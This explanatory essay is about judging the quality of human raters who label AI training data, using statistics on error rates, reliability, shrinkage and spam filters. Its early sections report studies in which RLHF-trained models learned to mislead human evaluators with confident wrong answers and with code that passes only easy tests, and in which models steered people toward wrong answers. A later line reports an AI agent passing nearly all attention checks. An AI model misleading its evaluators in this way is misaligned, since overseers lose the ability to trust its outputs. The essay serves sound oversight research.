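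The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how missing information can look like poor judgement. In one version, the customer reviews were not labelled by restaurant, and the models gave this as a reason in about 60% of the cases where they rejected a correct recommendation. Once the researchers added labels, the models stopped giving that reason and these false alarms fell sharply, though the susceptible models still made some.

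### Persuasive wrong answers

Training can make a model's mistakes harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

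After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, but the work was correct only slightly more often. The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering task. When the reward model was trained on judgements of the same task, people caught 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after it. When it was trained on public ratings of chatbots, the figure fell from 53% to 30%. The share of incorrect programs that people approved rose by 18 percentage points.

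With the task-specific reward model, people's overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. This suggests that their lower sensitivity was not just a greater readiness to approve. The answers contained invented or selective evidence and subtle reasoning errors. The programs passed the few simple tests that people typically wrote but failed harder ones. People worked under the same limits before and after the model changed, so a developer would be wrong to blame them for the drop in sensitivity.

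Longer reviews aren't always enough either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI inserted bugs into code and compared contractors with language models trained or instructed to write critiques. The models caught many more of the bugs, although the contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task. Some contractors lacked the knowledge a task needed, and OpenAI noted that their critiques didn't represent the best that people could do, so the result is better evidence about those contractors than about human reviewers in general.

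Those models are old, so the exact rates are out of date, but later experiments support the same conclusion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better at steering people towards wrong answers than humans with an incentive to persuade. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, none of which shows that the answer is true.

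AI assistance can help reviewers and still mislead them on particular cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an assistant that helped raters check facts. When raters saw the assistant's judgement, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the cases it got wrong. Search results alone, or a debate about the claim, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them. A developer that gives reviewers an assistant should therefore include seeds that the assistant gets wrong, because otherwise a reviewer who copies its every verdict can score perfectly.

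Some seeds should also be wrong answers from the current model, with its usual confident explanations, because a reviewer who can spot an older model's mistakes may miss the current model's.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its outputs, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output and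 to stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in products under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The duty covers systems in use, so it could cover someone who reviews a hiring system's decisions, but it doesn't set standards for people who rate training data.

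Article 14 sets no minimum sensitivity or d'. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance tests to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but a reviewer could satisfy every item and still miss most failures. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while testers counted how many bad outputs they caught, much as with seeded cases. This gives better evidence, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another system or team. The researchers suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

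## Working out how much of a score is chance

A rater who gets 38 of 50 gold items right scores 76%, but on another 50 items of the same kind she might have scored 70% or 84%. Her true accuracy is the share she would get right if she answered an unlimited number of such items. The developer sees only the score, so it will sometimes remove a rater whose score was low by chance.

A hypothetical pool of 200 raters shows how often this can happen. The 180 good raters are truly 85% accurate, and the 20 poor ones are truly 75% accurate. Each answers 50 gold items, and the developer removes anyone who scores below 80%, meaning anyone who makes 11 or more mistakes. A good rater makes 7.5 mistakes on average but has a 12% chance of making at least 11 and being removed. A poor rater makes 12.5 on average but has a 26% chance of making 10 or fewer and staying. Both chances come from the binomial distribution,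 which also gives the chance of getting any number of heads from a biased coin.

| Average result | Good raters | Poor raters |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 180 | 20 |
| Removed | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Kept | 158.4 | 5.2 |

The developer removes about 36 people, and 59% of them are good raters, even though the test catches nearly three in four poor raters. Good raters outnumber poor ones nine to one, so even a low failure rate among the good ones produces most of the failures. Removing these people raises the pool's average accuracy from 84% to 84.7%.

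### Intervals and repeated tests

The standard error measures how much a score typically differs from the rater's true accuracy. For a score *s* on *n* items, it is √(s(1 − s) / n), which is 6 percentage points for 76% on 50 items. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from 64% to 88%.

This simple method breaks down near 0% and 100%. A rater who got all 50 items right would have a standard error of zero, as if nobody could doubt that she is perfect. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

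[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 93% to 100% for the rater with no mistakes, and 63% to 86% for the one who scored 76%. Both 75% and 85% fall within the second range, so she could easily be either kind of rater.

Two raters with the same score may also deserve different treatment. A rater who gets 8 of 10 items right has an interval of 49% to 94%, while one who gets 160 of 200 right has an interval of 74% to 85%. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) argues for calculating intervals before firing anyone, because they help to separate error-prone workers from those who were unlucky on a few tasks. It adds that a company known for firing good workers will find it harder to attract new ones. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) used such intervals to decide which workers to remove in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*.

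The more often a developer tests, the more likely a good rater is to fail at least once by chance. If the developer repeats the 50-item test every month with new items, a good rater has a 0.88⁶ = 46% chance of passing all six tests in half a year, so 54% of good raters fail at least once.

Some developers wait for more than one failure. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in automatic judges, used an in-house team to score model answers and removed anyone who "repeatedly failed attention checks". How well such a rule works depends on what "repeatedly" means. The table shows the results of applying four possible rules to the 200 raters over six monthly tests, assuming that nobody's true accuracy changes.

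| The developer removes a rater for | Good raters removed | Poor raters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 54% (about 96) | over 99% (about 20) |
| Any two failures | 16% (about 28) | 99% (about 20) |
| Two failures in a row | 6% (about 12) | 94% (about 19) |
| Scoring below 80% on all 300 items together | under 1% (about 1) | 98% (about 20) |

The developer can therefore lose 96 good raters or about one, depending on how it combines the same 300 answers per rater. Pooling the answers works best because a month in which a rater barely fails no longer counts as much as one in which they fail badly. The drawback is that poor raters keep producing labels for six months. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear enough, can shorten the wait.

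### Reliability and shrinkage

The reliability of a score is the share of the variation in raters' scores that reflects real differences between them. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this variation. The average true accuracy in the pool is 84%, so the good raters are 1 point above it and the poor ones 9 points below:

real variance = 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9.0

Chance adds more. With accuracy in percent, a rater who is *a*% accurate has a chance variance of a(100 − a)/50 on a 50-item test, which is 25.5 for a good rater and 37.5 for a poor one:

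chance variance = 0.9 × 25.5 + 0.1 × 37.5 = 26.7

reliability = 9.0 / (9.0 + 26.7) = 0.25

About three quarters of the variation in these scores is chance. Chance variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, so a reliability of 0.5 would take about 150 items, and 0.8 would take about 590. Few raters see that many. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that, when gold items are the only evidence of a worker's quality, their number should equal the square root of the number of labels she provides. Under that rule, a rater who gives 2,500 labels should get 50 gold items, and she would have to give about 350,000 labels to get 590.

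Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If the 20 poor raters were 65% accurate instead of 75%, the same 50 items would have a reliability of 0.57, because the raters' real accuracies would differ more. A supplier can't assume that a reliability measured on a mixed group of applicants holds for the people it has already selected.

Once a developer knows the reliability, it can correct a score for luck. Each score is the rater's true accuracy plus an amount of luck unrelated to it. The best straight-line prediction of true accuracy from the score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the scores. Because the luck is unrelated to true accuracy, that covariance is just the real variance, so the slope is the reliability. This gives the formula for shrinkage:

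estimate = pool average + reliability × (score − pool average)

For the rater who scored 76%, the estimate is 84 + 0.25 × (76 − 84) = 82%.

The 82% estimate is an average, since every rater in this pool is either good (85% accurate) or poor (75% accurate). Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is one or the other. A good rater has a 3.3% chance of getting exactly 38 items right, so about 5.9 of the 180 good raters will do so. A poor rater has a 12.9% chance, which adds about 2.6 of the 20 poor raters. Of the 8.5 raters expected to score 76%, 5.9 are good, so this rater has a 70% chance of being good. Averaging 85% and 75% with weights of 70% and 30% gives 82% again.

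| Score | Chance that the rater is good |
|---|---|
| 78% | 81% |
| 76% | 70% |
| 74% | 55% |
| 72% | 39% |
| 70% | 25% |

A rater could fairly object that shrinkage bases her estimate partly on other people's work. If she had got the same 76% in a pool that averaged 70%, the formula would have lowered her estimate instead of raising it. The objection is strongest when the developer has tested her on only a few items, because the pool's average counts most then. The best answer is to test her on more items. The developer should also be able to justify its choice of pool, since grouping raters by country, for example, would lower some raters' estimates because of where they live.

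Raters in real pools differ in reliability by degree and don't divide neatly into two kinds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's answers in the PluriHarms dataset varied across requests on the same theme. Most raters varied less than they would have by answering at random, but they ranged continuously from steady to erratic. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a quality score for each rater in two public preference datasets. In MultiPref, most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, with a long tail below 0.4. In HelpSteer2, they ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

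The researchers take this spread as a reason to weight raters differently. They may be right, but estimated scores spread more widely than the true ones. In the invented pool, each rater has one of only two true accuracies, 10 points apart, yet their scores would typically range from about 64% to 96%.

When accuracy varies continuously, the useful figure is the probability that a rater's true accuracy is below the required standard. If true accuracies in the pool followed a bell curve with the same average and variance as before, a rater who scored 76% would have only about a 22% chance of being truly below 80%. Many raters would also be too close to the cut-off for any affordable test to sort them reliably. Pooling 300 items worked so well in the two-group example partly because nobody's true accuracy was near 80%.

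### Hard items and doubtful gold answers

So far we have assumed that every gold item is equally hard. If half of them are easy ones that good raters get right 95% of the time, and half are hard ones that they get right 75% of the time, good raters still average 85%, but a good rater's chance of failing depends on which items she draws. If she draws 25 of each kind, she fails about 11% of the time. If she draws 35 hard items and 15 easy ones, her expected score falls to 81% and she fails about a third of the time.

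Giving everyone the same items, or at least the same mix, removes this source of luck. Where that isn't possible, the developer can compare a rater's score with the score expected of good raters on the same items. The rater with 35 hard items should get 35 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.95 = 40.5 right. If she gets 39, her score of 78% is below the cut-off but only 1.5 items below expectation. Estimating an item's difficulty requires many answers from other raters, so the correction is least reliable for new items.

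Wrong gold answers, which lower good raters' scores the most, also make a test less reliable. Suppose the developer draws 50 two-option items separately for each rater, and each gold answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. A good rater now matches the gold answers 78% of the time and a poor one 70%, and the test's reliability drops from 0.25 to 0.14. If the developer keeps the cut-off at 80%, more than half of the good raters will fail.

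Some gold answers are uncertain because the expert who supplied them might have chosen differently on another day. Liu and colleagues proved that when a developer estimates a rater's effort from her agreement with an expert, the worst-case error of the estimate can't shrink faster than 1/(c√n), where n is the number of items and *c* measures how clear they are. If careful raters would prefer one answer 90% of the time and the expert is certain to choose it, c is 4 × (0.9 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the expert would choose it only 75% of the time, c falls to 0.4, and the developer needs four times as many items to reach the same bound.

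### Why the worst scorers improve

Many managers prefer to rank their staff and act on the bottom 10%. In the pool of 200, the 20 lowest scorers on one test would include about 11 poor raters and 9 good ones. This is better than the result of the 80% cut-off only because the pool happened to contain 20 poor raters, the same number the developer removed. The rule would remove 20 people even if everyone in the pool were equally good.

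The bottom 10% also changes from month to month. If the developer removed nobody and tested everyone again, only about 7 of those 20 raters would be in the bottom 10% a second time. The other 13 or so would move up with no change in their ability.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with very low scores tend to have had bad luck as well as lower ability, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. The 36 or so raters who fail the first test average about 75% on it. Their average true accuracy is 81%, so if the developer does nothing, they will average 81% next month and about 23 of them will pass.

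A developer that retrains all 36 will therefore see scores rise by 6 points and 63% of the raters pass, even if the training is useless. The same effect makes praise look harmful. About 20 raters will score 92% or more on the first test, with an average of 93%. Nearly all of them have a real accuracy of 85%, so their average will drop by about 8 points the following month. A manager who praised the best scorers and retrained the worst could easily conclude that praise makes people careless and that criticism works.

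A control group can separate the effect of training from luck. The developer divides the 36 raters at random into two groups of 18, retrains one group now, and retrains the other after the next test. If the untrained group rises from 75% to 81% and the trained group rises from 75% to 84%, the best estimate is that training caused 3 points of the trained group's 9-point gain. The division is random because if a manager chose the raters who seemed most willing to learn, those raters might have improved more even without training.

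Eighteen people per group is too few to be confident about a 3-point effect. With 50-item tests, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 110 raters per group, more than the developer has. The developer could run the same comparison over several rounds of training, or share results with other projects.

A developer that can't withhold training from anyone can still get a fairer baseline by testing the 36 raters again before training and using only the second score. Because the developer didn't select the raters by that score, bad luck doesn't bias it downward. This method doesn't rule out other causes of improvement, such as practice or an easier batch of items, so it provides weaker evidence than a control group.

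### Error rates for teachers and physicians

Schools and health insurers have rated individuals from noisy scores for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have measured how often the ratings go wrong. American school districts have used value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' test results. Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, derived formulas for the errors that result when a district compares teachers with its average, using either ordinary estimates or ones that apply shrinkage. In their simulations, the false alarm and miss rates were each about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. The overall error rates among all teachers whom the district could misclassify were lower, at 20% and 10%.

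Teachers' scores are also unstable over time. American RadioWorks' *Testing Teachers* describes a San Diego study in which 13% of the teachers whose pupils gained least in one year were among those with the largest gains the next. Chance can explain much of this, although Heather Hill, a Harvard researcher, called it "inexplicable" in the programme. If the groups were the bottom and top fifths, scores determined only by luck would have moved 20% of the bottom group to the top.

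Insurers scored physicians on cost because they wanted to steer patients towards those who provide cheaper care. In *Physician Cost Profiling*, Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues (2010) tested whether the insurers' methods could identify these physicians. They calculated the reliability of each physician's score using 2004 and 2005 claims from four Massachusetts health plans. Median reliability was only 0.05 for vascular surgeons, and 59% of all physicians had a reliability below 0.70, a common minimum. If insurers labelled the cheapest quarter as "lower cost", they would misclassify about 22% of physicians, only slightly fewer than the 25% they would misclassify by labelling nobody.

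The error rate was higher among the physicians who got the label. Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010) report in *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?* that half of the internists and two thirds of the cardiovascular surgeons labelled "lower cost" didn't deserve it. Similarly, in the pool of 200 raters, the test misclassifies only 13% overall, but 59% of the people it removes are good raters. A developer that reports only its overall error rate would hide the share of removals that are mistaken, which is the number that matters most to a rater facing removal.

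Insurers often tried to solve the problem by requiring a minimum sample, such as 30 episodes of care. Mehrotra and colleagues found that this was a poor substitute for checking reliability. Two doctors could each have more than 250 episodes, yet one's score could have a reliability of almost 0.95 while the other's was low. Adams and colleagues explain in their technical report that reliability depends on the number of observations, how much doctors really differ, and how much chance affects each score. A rule that every rater must answer 50 gold items fails for the same reason, because it sets only the number of observations.

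A significance test takes chance into account, but it misses more people. Adams, McGlynn and colleagues (2010), in *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles*, compared such a test with the insurers' practice of labelling the top and bottom quarters. The two methods put 29.5% of 8,689 physicians in different categories. Of the 2,184 physicians whom the quarter rule labelled expensive, 1,154 had costs that didn't differ significantly from the average in their specialty. Medical associations, whose members had an interest in the answer, had funded the researchers' work on other aspects of cost profiling, but the counts follow directly from the two rules.

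Insurers disliked significance tests because they feared the tests would label too few doctors. The researchers therefore also tried a looser threshold, a p-value of 0.20 instead of 0.05, and the share of doctors labelled cheap or expensive rose from 25% to 42%. A developer that removes only raters who score significantly below the pool's average of 84% faces the same choice. At the 0.05 level, the cut-off would be 72%, and the developer would remove about 2 good raters and 7 poor ones. At the 0.20 level, the cut-off would be 76%, and it would remove about 11 good raters and 12 poor ones. The right threshold depends on whether the developer would rather keep a poor rater or lose a good one.

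Reliability, shrinkage and regression to the mean work the same way for raters as for teachers and physicians, whether the score counts gold items, test gains or dollars. The error rates for teachers and physicians don't apply to raters, because they depend on how much the people in each group really differ and how noisy their scores are.

Developers can also assign gold items to raters at random, an advantage that schools and insurers lack. Schools rarely assign pupils to teachers at random, and doctors don't see a random sample of patients. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) describes a study that ran a value-added model backwards and found that knowing a pupil's fifth-grade teacher helped predict the pupil's fourth-grade score. A teacher can't affect results from the year before, so the model must have picked up differences between the pupils. Random assignment prevents this problem,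 and developers can run a similar check on their own scores. If other raters do unusually badly on the items that one rater received, the items probably explain that rater's low score.

Scores for whole teams or suppliers may be less noisy than scores for individual raters. Schochet and Chiang found that results for schools had less error than results for teachers. But when Mehrotra, Adams and Thomas (2010) compared physician groups with individual physicians, they found that a group's score, though more reliable, was a poor guide to any one doctor in it. A low average for a supplier can therefore justify investigating its instructions or working conditions, but not removing a particular rater.

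## Telling careless or dishonest work from honest disagreement

If a rater often disagrees with colleagues and the developer has ruled out chance, she may not be reading the answers, she may be deceiving the developer, or she may have read carefully and hold a minority view. In this invented example, five people choose between pairs of answers. Some pairs are clear gold items, which a careful person gets right 95% of the time. Others are contested, and colleagues split 70% to 30% on them.

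| Rater | Right on clear gold items | Matches a colleague on contested items | Makes the same choice when the pair returns in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a minority view | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the first answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Deliberately picks the worse answer | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Copies a chatbot that shares the majority view | 95% | 70% | 90% |

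If the developer removes everyone who matches colleagues less than 40% of the time on contested items, it will remove the saboteur but also the honest dissenter, and it will keep both people who never read an answer. Gold items work better because the dissenter gets them right. But the person who copies a chatbot does well on all three tests, so the developer needs other evidence to find her.

### Filters tested on known spammers

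Fleisig and colleagues tested whether three common filters can tell spammers, who answer without judging the item, from people who disagree. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers and recorded who the spammers were. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered met both requirements. For many of the others, no one had identified spammers, or the spammers' answers had since been lost.

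The first was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Its creators had labelled 19 of these people as spammers. In the second, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their own experience of crowdwork, and 40 of the workers were spammers.

The researchers ranked raters by each of three scores and removed the lowest, a few at a time. The first score was a rater's average kappa with each of the other raters. The second, MACE, estimates how often a rater actually judges an item before labeling it. The third, CrowdTruth, multiplies a rater's agreement with other raters by her agreement with their combined label, and gives less weight to disagreement on items that divide everyone.

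They counted a decision as correct if it removed a spammer or kept an honest rater, so removing nobody is correct for 85% of the raters in DICES and 81% in the Mechanical Turk survey. Compared with removing nobody, a filter gains a correct decision for each spammer it removes and loses one for each honest rater it removes, so it is more accurate only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers.

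In the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter achieved this at any cut-off. In DICES, average kappa and MACE did so when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they were most accurate when they removed 2–4%, or two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. Even a developer who knew that DICES had 19 spammers and removed the 19 lowest scorers would have lost at least as many honest raters as spammers.

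Filtering also distorted the remaining data. Labels usually became less varied, and the average label for each item eventually moved away from the honest raters' average. In the Mechanical Turk survey, this shift was small until the filters had removed about 5% of raters, so Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%. The exact figure is uncertain because it is based on only two datasets, and a project where half the raters are spammers would need a different one.

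To find out why they missed so many spammers, the researchers tested the filters on simulated spammers. All three did well against spammers who answered at random. The filters mostly failed against spammers who always gave the most common answer, although MACE found all of these in DICES.

Most real spammers gave labels that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat nearly the same answer throughout. Raters who do this can agree with their colleagues more often than those colleagues agree with each other, as can happen when a rater flags nothing in a mostly harmless queue.

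MACE can detect a rater who always gives the same answer only if that answer often differs from the one MACE infers is correct. Most questions in the Mechanical Turk survey had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always gave it appeared accurate.

The filters' results also depend on who counted as a spammer. The datasets' creators decided this from manual checks, attention checks, records such as timing, and the labels themselves. If they wrongly counted some honest raters as spammers, the filters look worse than they are. But because they relied partly on the labels, filters based on labels had an advantage. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the labels, such as time spent, a rater's past record and test questions with known answers.

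### Why consistent raters may not be right

A developer can avoid directly penalising minority opinions by filtering raters on how consistent their own ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They grouped the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings drawn at random. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

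The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half's. The researchers then simulated small teams by repeatedly drawing five raters per request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

This percentage is hard to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix. Letting only the consistent half of the raters vote, instead of all of them, changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 requests, so the published figure may combine the two. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the choice of raters affected many verdicts, but that doesn't show which verdicts were right.

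One reason is that raters can get a good ratio by judging by topic. Suppose two raters each score five requests about weapons and five about privacy. Rater A gives 90 to every weapons request and 30 to every privacy request, so her ratio is 0. Rater B considers how much damage each request could do, and her scores in each theme are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Her ratio is about 1.1, slightly worse than random, though she may have read the requests more carefully than Rater A.

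The 13-point gap could also come from raters using the scale differently or really disagreeing about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. Age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, instead treats the disagreements largely as real differences between people. It reports that models tailored to individual raters predicted ratings better than models of the consensus. If a rater's scores were pure noise, knowing who gave them wouldn't help to predict them. But a habit of scoring everything low is also predictable, so this result doesn't prove that each score reflects a considered view. All the raters were in the United States and worked in English, so neither interpretation has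 been tested on a wider population.

A developer could test whether the consistent half judges better by giving both halves requests that its written policy clearly settles. If the consistent raters got 90% of these right and the others 70%, that would be good evidence for filtering. If both halves got 90%, the developer would have little reason to prefer the stricter half.

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of a rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and a closer look at a rater's work before excluding her. The closer look matters because even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of consistency. If a rater gives the same rating both times on 17 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for her consistency runs from 64% to 95%.

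### When filtering creates agreement

Many projects filter on agreement and then report that agreement has improved. In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of computer-generated pictures of a person wearing a garment sold online. Shoppers on a fashion site rated each picture as natural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, or unnatural. Their only payment was entry in a lottery for a voucher worth about $20, so many of them may well have been careless.

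Each person rated 50 pictures, including five with obvious answers. The researchers removed anyone who failed these five, gave the same answer to more than 80% of the pictures, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60% of them. This cut the number of ratings from 1,149,144 to 480,412. They then dropped whole questionnaires with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.4 or less, which left 431,800 ratings, or 38% of the original number. Average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550.

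This rise is weak evidence that the remaining ratings are more accurate, because two of the filters select for agreement. Suppose 100 people all rate honestly, but 70 have lenient taste, 30 have strict taste, and the two groups disagree on 65% of the pictures. Two people chosen at random agree about 73% of the time. The 60% rule removes all 30 strict raters, even though they made no mistakes, and agreement rises to 100%. The average score then reflects only how lenient shoppers judge the pictures.

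Dropping questionnaires has a similar effect. Each questionnaire had its own set of pictures, so a low alpha could mean that the pictures were hard to judge. Dropping the lowest alphas also raises the average alpha without changing any ratings, just as dropping the rater who agrees least always raises average agreement.

The questions with obvious answers are more convincing because they don't depend on other people's taste. Hirakawa and colleagues report only the combined effect of the three rules for removing raters, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing careless people. Testing the remaining raters on new pictures wouldn't settle this, since the strict raters would have disagreed there too. A developer would learn more by having experts judge a random sample of removed and retained ratings without knowing which was which. If the experts support the removed ratings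 as often as the retained ones, the filter is probably removing honest disagreement.

### Estimating a separate answer for each group

Ivey and colleagues developed NUTMEG to separate careless raters from groups with different opinions. It works like MACE, except that each group of raters can have a different true label for an item. The model assumes that a rater who actually judges the item gives her group's label.

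Suppose three raters from one group call an answer rude and two from another call it polite. MACE would tend to label the answer "rude" and lower the other two raters' scores. NUTMEG can label it rude for the first group and polite for the second, and rate all five people as competent.

NUTMEG's scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with raters' true competence in the simulations where MACE's averaged only 0.58. NUTMEG recovered the majority's labels about as well as the older methods did and the minority's much better. It was less reliable at the extremes, overestimating disagreement when groups almost never disagreed and underestimating it when they almost always did.

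NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. With five labels per item, a group that makes up 30% of the raters is missing from about 0.7⁵ = 17% of items, and a group that makes up 10% is missing from 59%. When only one member of the group labelled an item, an honest difference is hard for the model to distinguish from a careless click. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to get 92% of labels right for a 30% minority, but a 10% minority needed more than 15 per item. Recruiting more people from the small group is therefore more efficient than collecting more labels from everyone.

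Ivey and colleagues trained models on real ratings from people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. They think people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons that had little to do with these groups.

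The developer also has to choose the groups and collect personal information to assign people to them. If it chooses the wrong groups, NUTMEG will still treat a minority within a group as mistaken. Ivey and colleagues mention that a developer could instead group raters by how they label, but they haven't tested this. Raters who always pick the longer answer would then form their own group, and NUTMEG would treat their habit as that group's true opinion.

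### Contractors who use AI, and one who sabotages

All these methods look for unusual raters, but a rater who copies a chatbot may look ordinary or even excellent. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that suppliers had dismissed several contractors for doing this on OpenAI projects. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects could involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said people are "let go for it all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Cox's sources were anonymous, and he did not say how many contractors were dismissed in total.

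One document tells reviewers how to check other contractors for AI use. It bans AI detectors, including GPTZero, as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They should look at the overall pattern of a person's work instead of relying on one clue, and they must not tell the person why they suspect AI, because this could make AI use easier to hide. But an honest contractor can't answer an accusation without knowing the reasons for it, and the law may entitle them to those reasons.

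Clues that a contractor has used AI include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Contractors also post examples in chat channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and "usually the answer is yes", one of them said. These answers are colleagues' opinions of work that someone already suspected, so they don't show how often such suspicions are right. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes anyone whose use of AI it has confirmed.

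A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people rate answers too. How much it matters depends on how many people label each item. Suppose a developer takes the majority vote of five people who are each right 80% of the time and err independently, which gives the right answer 94% of the time. If one of the five chooses at random instead, this falls to 90%, and if one always picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 85%. If only one person labels each item, every sabotaged choice goes into the data.

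Constant sabotage is easy to detect on gold items because a saboteur scores far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Dawid and Skene's method can even use the saboteur's labels, since a rater who is nearly always wrong reveals the right answer. MACE can't use them this way because it assumes that a rater who judges an item gives the true label. Occasional sabotage is much harder to detect. A contractor who is normally right 90% of the time but sabotages one item in ten will score about 82% on gold items, as an honest but less skilled rater might.

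### How common AI use is, and what checks can detect

There are few public figures for AI use by professional raters, so the best evidence comes from people who take paid surveys. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which nearly a third of about 800 participants from the recruitment site Prolific said they had used a language model in some of their survey work. About two thirds said they had never used one for questions requiring a written answer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of 34%, probably from the same research, and notes that answers written by AI were more alike than people's own.

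The share of answers written by AI in a particular study can be much lower. According to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study*, clearly asking participants not to use AI and explaining why reduced its use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Combining disabled copy and paste with source text shown as an image cut AI use nearly in half. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) supports an even lower estimate, but adds that researchers routinely approve submissions that involve AI.

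Some of these figures are disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study by Prolific that concluded chatbots are not yet a serious presence in online surveys. The study's participants had high approval ratings, so they may have been more honest than most. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers test its detector.

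In 2025, Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass 99.8% of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). Passing an attention check is therefore almost no evidence that a person did the work, since a chatbot can easily follow the instruction hidden in the check. As *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* points out, this result doesn't show that many people use such agents.

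Attention checks also flag some honest raters. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) examines a survey with four such checks and finds only modest correlations between them. Careless people sometimes pass by luck, and attentive people sometimes fail because they misread the instruction. If 10% of raters are careless and fail 60% of checks, and the other 90% are attentive and fail 5% of them, then 43% of the raters who fail a single check are attentive.

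A failed check is a better reason to review someone's work than to reject it. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 people, two of whom each missed one of three checks. The researchers read those two participants' other answers, found them coherent and complete, and kept their responses.

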